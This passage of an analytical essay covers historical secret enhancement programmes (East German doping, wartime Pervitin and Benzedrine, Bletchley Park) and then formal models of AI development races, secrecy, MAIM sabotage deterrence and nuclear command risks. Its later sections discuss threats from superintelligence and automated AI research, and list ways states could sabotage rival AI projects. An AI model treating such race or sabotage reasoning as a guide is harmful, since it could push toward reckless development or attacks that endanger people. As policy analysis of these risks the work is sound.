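No East German athlete publicly failed a test after 1977, but many people were suspicious. When journalists at the 1976 Olympics asked about the female swimmers' deep voices, a coach replied that they had come to swim, not to sing. A young woman who fled to the West brought her "vitamin" pills, and a laboratory there identified them as Oral-Turinabol. The press reported her story widely, but the sports authorities did nothing. Proof of the government's role came only after the regime fell. Officials had tried to destroy every copy of the 1974 plan, but the Stasi had kept one.

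The drugs behind this success seriously harmed athletes. In 1977 a shot-putter fell into a coma with liver failure, and the hospital's doctors blamed steroids. The authorities confiscated his medical records and kept him in a closed hospital for almost a year. He first spoke publicly about it in 1994. Surgeons removed breast tissue from 12 male weightlifters. Many women developed permanently deeper voices or heavy body hair. If a woman became pregnant while taking the drugs, officials ordered an abortion.

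Spitzer and Bley report that 75 per cent of one group of former athletes have arthrosis, a wearing down of the joints, compared with 28.7 per cent of Germans in their fifties. That group had gone through medical assessments, so it may be sicker than former athletes in general. The harm from steroids is also hard to separate from the harm from extreme training, though steroids made that training possible.

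German courts later convicted 49 people, 17 of whom received suspended prison sentences. The government made one-off payments of €10,500 to 1,643 athletes. To get a regular pension, former athletes have to show which drugs they took, when, and in what doses. Few can, because their doctors and coaches hid this from them.

Other countries doped athletes too. *Sex differences in elite track and field performances* mentions several state programmes, including the Soviet one. It's hard to say how much anyone copied from East Germany, because steroids were already common among men elsewhere. East Germany was ahead mainly in doping women and evading drug tests. Franke and Berendonk think its success with women encouraged others, including Americans and West Germans, from the mid-1970s. After 1990, East German coaches and scientists were free to work abroad. In 1993 an American medallist tested positive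 for mestanolone, a steroid that East German doctors had given to female gymnasts although it wasn't approved for human use.

### Stimulants in the Second World War

In the winter of 1937, a Berlin company began selling methamphetamine openly, without a prescription, under the name Pervitin. *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?* reports that a Berlin military academy tested a stimulant of this type on its students in September 1938, alongside caffeine and a placebo. Otto Ranke, who led the army's research on physiology, thought Pervitin would be excellent for "rousing a weary squad". He took it every day himself, according to *How Methamphetamine Became Part of Nazi Military Strategy* (Andreas, 2020). Many people in the early tests never learned what they were taking, according to Psychiatric Times' *What do we know about the health and drug consumption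 habits*.

The German army used Pervitin, a brand of methamphetamine, in Poland in September 1939. Between April and July 1940, when Germany conquered much of western Europe, its servicemen received more than 35 million tablets. The medical historian Peter Steinkamp has said that the Blitzkrieg "was founded on methamphetamine". But Germany had about three million men in the west, so this was fewer than 12 tablets each over four months, though tank crews and drivers probably took far more. Nobody compared similar units with and without the drug, so its effect cannot be separated from those of German tactics and French mistakes.

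Doctors soon noticed that users needed longer and longer to recover and that frequent users got less from each dose. Spiegel Online's *The Nazi Death Machine* also mentions circulatory problems and a few deaths. Leonardo Conti, the Reich's health leader, warned about the risks, and the government made Pervitin a prescription drug. It tightened the rules again in July 1941, but this had limited effect on the army. Racine's *Blood, Meth, and Tears* (2019) summarises research by Snelders and Pieters, who argue that soldiers chose to take and misuse Pervitin rather than being ordered to.

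Pugh (2016), in *The Royal Air Force, Bomber Command and the use of Benzedrine Sulphate*, found that an RAF officer asked the medical staff about a "harmless stimulant" for aircrews in August 1939, before the war began. The RAF then banned its pilots from using Benzedrine, a brand of amphetamine, on duty and spent three years studying it. Britain therefore does not seem to have been simply copying a rival when its Chiefs of Staff discussed stimulants in September 1940, although British newspapers were writing about "drugged" German soldiers by that summer.

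In 1941 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett advised the RAF that Benzedrine did not improve performance but could stop it from getting worse. Roland Winfield, an RAF doctor, then studied its effects on bomber crews during 20 operations. The test was realistic, but it wasn't rigorous because Winfield knew who had taken the drug. The RAF approved Benzedrine in November 1942, on condition that doctors supervised its use. A month earlier, a senior army doctor had authorised "pep tablets" for an armoured corps in Egypt, according to the NZ Herald.

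Historians disagree about how much the tests mattered. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in *Medical science and the military* (2011) that they never gave solid grounds for using amphetamine and came too late to be decisive. He thinks British and American officers adopted it because it made men more confident and aggressive. Pugh disagrees about the RAF, whose leaders worried about the drug's effects on mood and mainly wanted crews to stay awake on the flight home. The RAF knew the Germans were using stimulants for more than two years before it adopted amphetamine, so it was not rushing to match them.

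### Bletchley Park

The German armed forces encrypted their radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose rotors scrambled each letter differently. An army operator chose three of five rotors and put them in order, which allowed 60 arrangements. Each arrangement had 17,576 (26³) starting positions, which makes about a million combinations. A plugboard that swapped pairs of letters multiplied that by about 150 trillion. The Germans usually changed the settings every day, and nobody could try every combination.

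Polish mathematicians had been reading Enigma messages since the early 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. At Bletchley, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed the bombe, an electromechanical machine that searched for the day's settings. An analyst started by guessing a phrase in the message, such as the standard opening of a weather report. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so the analyst could rule out any place where a letter of the guess lined up with the same letter in the encrypted message. For a 20-letter phrase, this rule eliminates more than half of the wrong places. The bombe then ran through the rotor positions and stopped at the few consistent with the guess, without trying every plugboard setting. Analysts checked these and worked out the remaining settings.

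A bombe needed a good guess at part of a message's text to work, so it enhanced the analysts rather than replacing them. Bletchley had its first bombe in March 1940, and Britain had about 200 by the end of the war. By then some 9,000 people worked at Bletchley. From 1944 its codebreakers also used Colossus, an early electronic computer, against the cipher of the German high command.

Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British intelligence, estimated that Bletchley's work shortened the war by at least two years. His estimate can't be checked, and the atomic bomb might have ended the war in 1945 anyway. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and for about ten months Bletchley could hardly read their messages. The Allies lost many more ships that year, but this was partly because the United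 States had just entered the war and the ships off its coast were badly protected.

Fear of exposure limited how the British could use what they learned. If German commanders lost every convoy they mentioned by radio, they might work out why. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane for the crew to see, so that the Germans would blame the plane. In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypted messages to hunt German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty planned to spare two of them to avoid suspicion, but British warships came across both by chance and attacked them. The Germans investigated their losses and decided that Enigma was still secure.

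Nobody knows how many opportunities the British missed because of this caution, since a convoy they let through looks the same in the records as one they never found. Most historians think Churchill didn't know that Coventry was the target when the Luftwaffe bombed it in 1940, despite the popular story that he let the raid happen to protect the secret.

Germany did not discover the secret during the war. Most of the British public first heard of it in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. The Soviet Union had known much earlier, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, passed decrypted messages to its agents during the war. Britain shared its methods with the United States, which built its own bombes, but Germany could not copy the machine because it didn't know about it. The people at Bletchley suffered much less than the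 East German athletes, but for decades they could not tell their families what they had done, and the engineers behind Colossus got little credit.

### Where the gains and the harm came from

The extra 2 metres improved the East German shot-putter's distance by about 11 per cent, enough for a world record. By Lanchester's formula, an army whose soldiers became 11 per cent more effective would still lose about two thirds of its troops in beating a previously equal opponent. In sport, as JASON's calculation about East Germany assumed, only the order of finish counts, and a rival can't make up for a weaker shot-putter by entering more athletes.

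Athletes also know years in advance when the final will be held, so a doctor can time the drug for it. Soldiers have to fight again the next day. Pervitin only let them postpone sleep, which may have been worthwhile in a six-week campaign but was less useful in a six-year war. Bletchley's advantage was of another kind, since the bombes let codebreakers read messages in time to use them, when otherwise they would not have read them at all.

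Drugs act on the body, so the people they harmed were evidence of their use. The East German authorities could not treat the shot-putter's liver openly without admitting what had damaged it. One secret thesis recorded side effects in 365 athletes, but neither the athletes nor most doctors could read it. Wartime Germany hid less, and Conti warned the public about Pervitin. Even so, test subjects who don't know what they have taken can't connect it with their symptoms. An AI adviser is more like a bombe, which had no side effects to hide. A state that used enhancement drugs or implants would be tempted to conceal any harm they caused, as East German officials did.

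Secrecy protected methods much better than ideas. Steroids and amphetamines were already on the market, so foreign athletes and armies could think of using them without spying. It was far harder to guess how to pass a testosterone test or build a bombe.

### The programmes nobody knows about

These cases show that governments can keep a programme with thousands of participants secret for years, and that a secret programme can produce a real advantage. But the three cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how often secret enhancement works.

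Historians can study German doping and Pervitin because the regimes behind them collapsed and their files became available, and they can study Bletchley because Britain eventually released the records. A government still in power that has never opened its files may have done something similar without anyone knowing. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* notes that the public knows more about past military use of stimulants than about current use.

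Failures are especially likely to be missing from the record, since they produce no world records or famous victories to investigate. If states ran 40 secret enhancement programmes and 10 worked, and historians found out about 60 per cent of the successes but only 10 per cent of the failures, they would know of six successes and three failures. Two thirds of the known programmes would have worked, compared with one quarter of all programmes. Historians do know about the CIA's failed MKULTRA programme, but the agency's director had most of its files destroyed in 1973.

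The same problem affects estimates of how long secrets last. Bletchley's was kept from the public for about 30 years, and East Germany's lasted just over 20. But historians can only measure secrets that have come out, so the average leaves out any that governments have kept for longer and are still keeping.

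## Does secrecy make a race more dangerous?

Secrecy helped East German officials hide the harm they did to athletes, but it might also make a race safer, because two teams that can't see how close the race is may have less reason to cut corners. In formal models, secrecy makes a race safer under some conditions and more dangerous under others.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

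A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The size of µ also matters, because if capabilities differ little, a team can win mainly by skipping precautions.

With n teams, the equilibrium level of safety depends on what the teams know. None of these formulas can take safety above 1.

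- If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose s = µ/(n·e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(n·e − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The last formula comes from comparing the second team's two options. To overtake the leader, it has to set its safety just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)·s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so if the leader's safety were any higher, the second team would overtake it.

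Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7, e is 1 and µ is 2. If they know nothing, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team knows it is near the top of the range and chooses a safety of 0.9, so the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. If it also learns that its rival is at 1.7, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If it learned instead that its rival was at 0.4, it could be completely safe.

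The table shows the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 6 | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

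In the first two rows, the risk is greater when the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes big risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong. As µ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

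In the third row, knowing more about rivals lowers the risk. The teams there are less hostile, so a team that sees it is well behind is content to lose, and the leader can be careful. Without that knowledge, even the strongest possible team would choose a safety of only 0.67. The fourth row suggests that the number of competitors can matter much more than what they know about each other.

Secrecy can't produce the first column, because a team that hides its work still knows what it has achieved. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the first column, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. The difference between the second and third columns shows the effect of secrecy, which lowers the risk in two rows, raises it in one and makes almost no difference in the other.

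### When luck decides part of the race

The highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of its assumptions but added luck. If two states have scores kA and kB, the first wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m·(kA − kB)))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If A's score is 0.2 higher than B's, A wins 60 per cent of the time when m is 2 and 98 per cent of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

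More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether disclosure makes the race safer. In the main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities if m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time.

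Disclosure makes states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but leads them to sacrifice safety when they learn they are close. The second effect is weak when luck plays a large part, because a small sacrifice of safety hardly changes who wins. The role of luck has much less effect on the behavior of a state that knows only that it is weak, and such a state keeps taking risks.

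By this reasoning, disclosure should be safer early in the search for an enhancement drug, when nobody knows which molecules will work. It could be riskier when two laboratories are making predictable improvements to similar AI advisers. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same change in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much more precise, and the American government greatly increased its spending. But the United States had also just entered the war, which would have been reason enough to spend more.

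Emery-Xu and colleagues give two examples of how a small gap affects a race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone how far the Soviet programme had come. The United States failed to launch a satellite that December and succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without provoking a race, though its neighbours could hardly have raced anyway. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the researchers picked one for each situation they wanted to explain.

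In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race that unfolds over time. In their model, a larger gap between the competitors lowers the risk if they are mild rivals but raises it if they are bitter enemies.

In every version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, races are at least as safe when the competitors care more about avoiding a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies mind accidents more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy. The idea that democracies are more careful comes from research on casualties in war, so it may not apply to laboratories. But a government would probably also take less care if it merely believed its rival was reckless. American claims that China has looser ethics could therefore make American programmes less safe, even if the claims are wrong.

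### Learning too late that a rival has stopped

In both models, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. Secrecy may keep a team from noticing when its rival slows down, so the models leave out a major drawback of secrecy.

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause in AI development if all their competitors joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. In the model, the danger depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop if the other does too.

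If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, it stops too, so the first to stop knows that its rival will follow. If firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. For example, suppose a joint halt is worth 10 to each firm, but the first to stop loses 2 for every month that its rival carries on. If the rival notices after one month, stopping first is worth 8. If it takes six months, stopping first is worth −2, so neither firm wants to stop first.

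AI companies already learn about each other's internal capabilities only after a delay, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes such a delay in its model of their race.

Faster detection does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster, while if it is high, they very probably stop. At levels in between, somewhat faster detection can make an early halt harder, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection removes this problem.

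Secrecy can also keep rivals from making a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe one in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the prize for being ahead is large, the deal works only for certain gaps between leader and follower. Rivals that hide their progress may not know how large the gap is, and so may not know whether they could make such a deal.

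### Openness about science, capabilities and safety

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered separately what happens when developers share their science, their capabilities and their safety methods. His main concern was superintelligence.

Openness about science and computer code worried Bostrom most. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so the race is closer. A leader might need six more months to make its system safe after everything else is finished. It can take that time if it is two years ahead, but in a close race it would lose first place by doing so. It would also struggle to use a safety measure that slowed the system down. Bostrom thought that publishing science might do little harm while advanced AI was still far off, because the ideas would have spread anyway by the time they mattered.

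Openness about capabilities lets governments and the public prepare and shows them when to intervene, but it can also intensify the race, as in the models. He argued that openness about goals and about who controls a project is generally good, because competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety.

Bostrom found openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. One reason is that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. Users notice immediately if an AI adviser gives useless answers, but one that is wrong only in rare emergencies may look perfect for years. Outsiders who can see the safety methods are more likely to question the developer's optimism.

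This argument applies well to enhancement. A military laboratory that discovers that its stimulant damages the heart could publish that finding, and how to detect the damage, without revealing how to make the drug. Other laboratories could then avoid similar molecules.

Ding's model shows when such a warning is worthwhile even though it may make a rival speed up. Voluntary warnings reduce the overall danger if a laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory would not publish if it expected its rival's reaction to add more danger than the warning removed. Warnings are no longer certain to reduce the danger if someone pays laboratories to publish, since they may then publish warnings that do more harm than good. The same would be true for the heart drug, because an injury to a rival's pilots would not hurt the laboratory.

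### The missile gap

All these models assume that a state without information about its rival makes a sensible guess. During the Cold War, American guesses about Soviet missiles were badly wrong for several years.

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. A CIA history (1975) attributes the dispute over Soviet missile numbers to "an information gap of major proportions", which intelligence sources closed only in late 1961.

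That September, a memorandum in the State Department's published records listed American estimates of Soviet launchers for the middle of the year, which ranged from "a few" to 125. A new intelligence estimate the same month, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number at 10 to 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the Soviet Union actually had four missiles and the United States had 40. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, aerial and satellite photographs eventually gave the agency a more accurate count.

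Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly disclosing its capabilities. It had an obvious reason not to, since doing so would have shown how far behind it was.

The missile gap is weaker evidence of the danger of secrecy than it first appears. The United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to over 1,000 in 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Some were probably already on order, but fear of a hidden Soviet lead cannot have been the only reason to build so many. Better information might not have stopped the atomic bomb either. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, but the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

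Assuming the worst about a rival can be reasonable. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival has a secret AI adviser, and that it would lose 10 units of value if it faced one unprepared. A matching programme would use up 2 units. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 3, so the ministry starts the programme. But by its own estimate, there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival has no such adviser, and if the rival hears about the new programme, it may start one of its own.

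Mistakes about a rival's AI may last longer than mistakes about its missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. They also worry that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. They see less secrecy today than in the nuclear arms race and doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, but they think China may feel compelled to start if Americans keep saying that it already is.

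### When only one side gets hurt

The result that secrecy can make a race safer comes from models in which a disaster caused by the winner harms everyone equally. Most failed enhancements would harm only the side that used them, so the racers would have different reasons for taking risks.

Suppose again that enmity is 1, that both sides know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by 0.2. If a disaster harms everyone, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent. If a failure instead harms only the winner's own people, the loser gets 0.5 because it doesn't have to face an enhanced enemy. The follower then has less reason to hurry, since it benefits if a careless leader fails. It expects 0.5·(1 − s) from waiting and s − 0.2 from overtaking, where s is the leader's safety. These are equal when s is about 0.47, so the risk falls to 53 per cent.

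That assumes officials fully count the harm to their own people. Officials who don't take the drug themselves might value a victory that injured their soldiers at 0.4 instead of 0. A follower that took no precautions would then get 0.4, which is what it would expect from waiting if the leader's safety were 0.2. The leader's safety therefore falls back to 0.2, and the risk returns to 80 per cent.

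Some enhancements could still harm both sides. An AI adviser that wrongly reported an incoming attack might start a war. Accidents in biological research may harm only the country doing the research, or they may spread to others. An anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, which spread internationally, probably came from a laboratory. A genetic enhancement that used a virus able to spread between people would also risk harming other countries.

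For most drugs and implants, hiding a close race from rivals would probably do less good than the models suggest. Few enhancements offer a prize large enough to make both sides abandon all caution, and luck plays a large part in finding a drug. But losing outside scrutiny can do harm even without a shared disaster. If a secret trial misses a dangerous side effect, the volunteers suffer first, and doctors outside the programme can't warn them.

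## Could rivals detect a hidden programme, and what could they do?

How easily a rival can detect a programme depends mostly on the equipment and people the programme needs. Training a leading AI model takes buildings that satellites can photograph. An agency that gives its analysts an existing model may not have to build anything. Research on implants or drugs falls in between.

### What each kind of programme gives away

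Developers train the strongest models on billions of dollars' worth of chips. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the data centres that hold these chips are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily hide them underground. A rival can photograph the buildings, estimate how much electricity they use and try to count the chips going in.

These measurements show roughly how much computing power a state has, but not what it is doing with it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. He also gives a real example of the opposite mistake, underestimating a rival because it has less hardware.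 In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and hardware than American companies were using, partly thanks to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

An AI adviser inside an agency would leave far fewer traces. Suppose an agency runs a downloaded model for 1,000 analysts on 20 servers that draw 10 kilowatts each. Together they draw 200 kilowatts, which a large office building can supply. A 200-megawatt training centre draws a thousand times as much. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House, Sarah Kreps notes that AI has no visible indicator comparable to a count of missiles, because the important progress lies in data, code and private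 computers. If the agency buys access to a commercial model instead, some of the seller's staff will know about the contract, but perhaps not how the analysts use the model. A rival would probably learn about such a programme from someone who talked, or by breaking into the agency's network.

An implant programme is harder to hide, partly because some of its equipment crosses borders. That is how American officials learned that a Chinese military institute had bought Plexon's recording systems. But a hospital treating paralysed veterans would buy similar equipment and employ similar surgeons. To tell the two apart, a rival would have to find out whether the patients had been healthy before their operations.

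A drug programme needs less equipment, but many people take the drug, so a rival might test the blood of a captured pilot or obtain a tablet from a defector, as West German chemists did with East Germany's "vitamin" pills. Blood tests work best when the chemist already knows which molecule to look for. By the time pilots are taking the drug, its developers have finished most of their research, so a rival that detects it then is too late to prevent the discovery.

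### Why a rival might act before the advantage arrives

A state that detects a programme may want to stop it even if its rival has no plans to attack anyone. Political scientists explain this as a commitment problem. The rising side can promise not to use its future strength, and may mean it, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

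Suppose A and B are dividing territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. They split the territory equally, since each would expect only 50 − 10 = 40 from a war. Then B starts an enhancement programme that will raise its chance of winning to 80 per cent. Once the programme succeeds, B can demand a new division that reflects its strength and leaves A with 20. A therefore does better to fight now, for an expected 40. Both would prefer to keep the equal split permanently than to fight now, but A can't rely on B to honour it once B is stronger.

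If the programme would raise B's chance of winning to only 55 per cent, A would still get 45 in the new division and would have no reason to fight for 40. In this example, a preventive war makes sense only if power will shift by more than the 10 points A would lose by fighting. Most enhancements are unlikely to shift power that much.

An attacker loses much less from sabotage than from war, however. If A could permanently stop the smaller programme with a cyberattack, at a loss of 2 points, it would keep 48 instead of 45. A small advantage that would never justify an invasion could therefore tempt a rival to sabotage. The calculation leaves out the chance that B discovers who did it and retaliates, in which case A could easily lose more than the 3 points it gains.

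In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller of RAND lists targets a state might attack to slow a rival's AI, including laboratories, chip factories, power stations, researchers and investors. The methods include missile strikes, hacking and assassination, and states have used or considered nearly all of them against nuclear programmes. An enhancement programme has few large buildings to bomb, so a saboteur would be more likely to target its chemists, surgeons or data.

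Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about a technology matter more than what it can do, so a state may attack a programme that was never going to work. He therefore advises a leading state not to oversell its AI, but admits that the US government has little influence over companies that exaggerate to attract investors. He also points out that China might not want to stop American AI research. If it expects to copy the results and put them to use faster, attacking the laboratories would destroy the research it hopes to steal.

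James Fearon, another contributor, argues that even an AI as capable as people at nearly everything could not reliably let one nuclear power disarm another. The defender can move its missiles at random, build decoys and keep submarines at sea, and the attacker can't test its plan in advance. A nuclear state that falls behind in AI can therefore still deter an invasion. If Fearon is right about AI that powerful, a nuclear state has even less to fear from a rival whose pilots are better rested. States without nuclear weapons have more reason to worry, as do states fighting over territory that neither side would use nuclear weapons to defend.

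### Deterring each other by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using states' temptation to sabotage rival AI projects as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Since every state can expect this, none should try.

For this to work, each state has to watch the others' AI projects. If one project nears a dangerous threshold, rivals protest, then carry out limited sabotage, then threaten something worse, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. The threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja most want states to watch for is AI research that runs without people, in which many AI systems design their successors. States would talk regularly about which activities they would not tolerate. They would also build data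 centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals panicked.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it relies on stopping a project before it pays off, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attack after it has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They argue that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged the project.

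Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. Suppose the project is worth 10 and sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of destroying it. Carrying on is worth 3 on average, and halting is worth nothing. The threat deters the state only if successful sabotage also does other damage worth more than about 4.3. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state carries on, because the state has to divert money from research to protection and its rivals get a clearer idea of its intentions.

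Arnold objects that rivals can't observe progress well enough to know when to act. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress if a better algorithm can replace them. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report. A dozen or more American laboratories work on leading models, some at several sites, and Chinese laboratories are hard to infiltrate. Spying also makes matters worse, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the work too, and the rival has a strong incentive to plant false information.

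Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose 5 per cent of a rival's large AI projects are dangerous, and analysts raise the alarm for 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false. A government that waited for better evidence would raise fewer false alarms but might miss a dangerous project. Arnold fears that each side would come to think it must attack first, because it expects the other to suspect it and attack. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says the nuclear analogy is limited partly because it is hard to see when a rival reaches the threshold.

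Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor observation makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They add that in most projections, months or years pass between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. Their first point is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Arnold, because if governments come to accept sabotage as normal self-defence, which Hendrycks and Khoja want, a false alarm is more likely to end in an attack.

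Others disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps argues that the danger is greatest during the long period when states are unsure of each other's progress, so fast, visible development could be safer than slow, secret development. But she assumes that governments can see test results and the scale of training. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter, thinks the speed itself is dangerous. He notes that the three leading AI companies' safety policies allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Kreps's argument for speed would not cover a hidden enhancement programme, because its progress would not be visible, but Brundage's concern would still apply.

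MAIM fits human-enhancing AI poorly because it needs a threat serious enough to justify an attack and a target that saboteurs can find and disable. An adviser running on 20 servers in a basement is hard to find and easy to replace, and chemists can reopen a damaged laboratory elsewhere. A rival can more easily change its codes, give its own staff a similar adviser, or feed the other side's adviser false reports.

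Mueller describes three ways a state that fears sabotage can also try to make it less attractive to a rival: protecting the programme, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival or offering it a share of the benefits. These can conflict, since sharing technology reduces suspicion but may make the rival stronger. He thinks the best measures are those that threaten nobody, such as keeping backup facilities and getting better at identifying attackers. An enhancement programme could cheaply keep copies of its data in several places.

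### Faster nuclear decisions

Hidden enhancement would be especially worrying in nuclear command, where people have only minutes to decide. *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* (Favaro and Schwarz, 2022), an article for the Arms Control Association, describes how the United States would launch a nuclear strike. The president confers briefly with advisers. If the president orders a strike, officers authenticate the order and send it in code, and the missile crews check the code before launching. Land-based missiles can be launched within five minutes of the decision, and submarine missiles within 15.

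Favaro and Schwarz imagine brain-computer interfaces at three points in nuclear decision-making. An AI might send its recommendations straight to a senior commander's brain while the president was still consulting. The commander would have more information, but it might be inaccurate, and people tend to accept a machine's advice uncritically. Launch crews might receive and authenticate orders through linked implants, which would leave less time to notice a mistake and give hackers a way in. An officer watching for enemy missiles, as Petrov was in 1983, might receive a false warning through an implant and be unable to tell the system's judgment from his own.

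These are thought experiments, and Favaro and Schwarz say that widespread enhancement is still some way off. The third is the most troubling. The doctors in the kidney trial made their own diagnosis first, but an officer with an implant might never get to form an independent view.

If an interface cuts ten seconds from sending a launch order, a government could launch ten seconds sooner or give the president ten more seconds to think. A rival couldn't tell which the government had chosen, so it might assume the faster launch and shorten its own procedures. The rival would have less reason to do so if it was confident that enough of its missiles would survive an attack.

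Some enhancements could make nuclear war less likely. During long alerts, missile crews have reported hallucinations, poor balance and slowed movements. Wearable sensors could show when an operator needs relief. A government could safely tell its rivals about these sensors, and might even encourage them to use the same ones, since neither side benefits when the other's crews are exhausted.

### When inspection reveals too much

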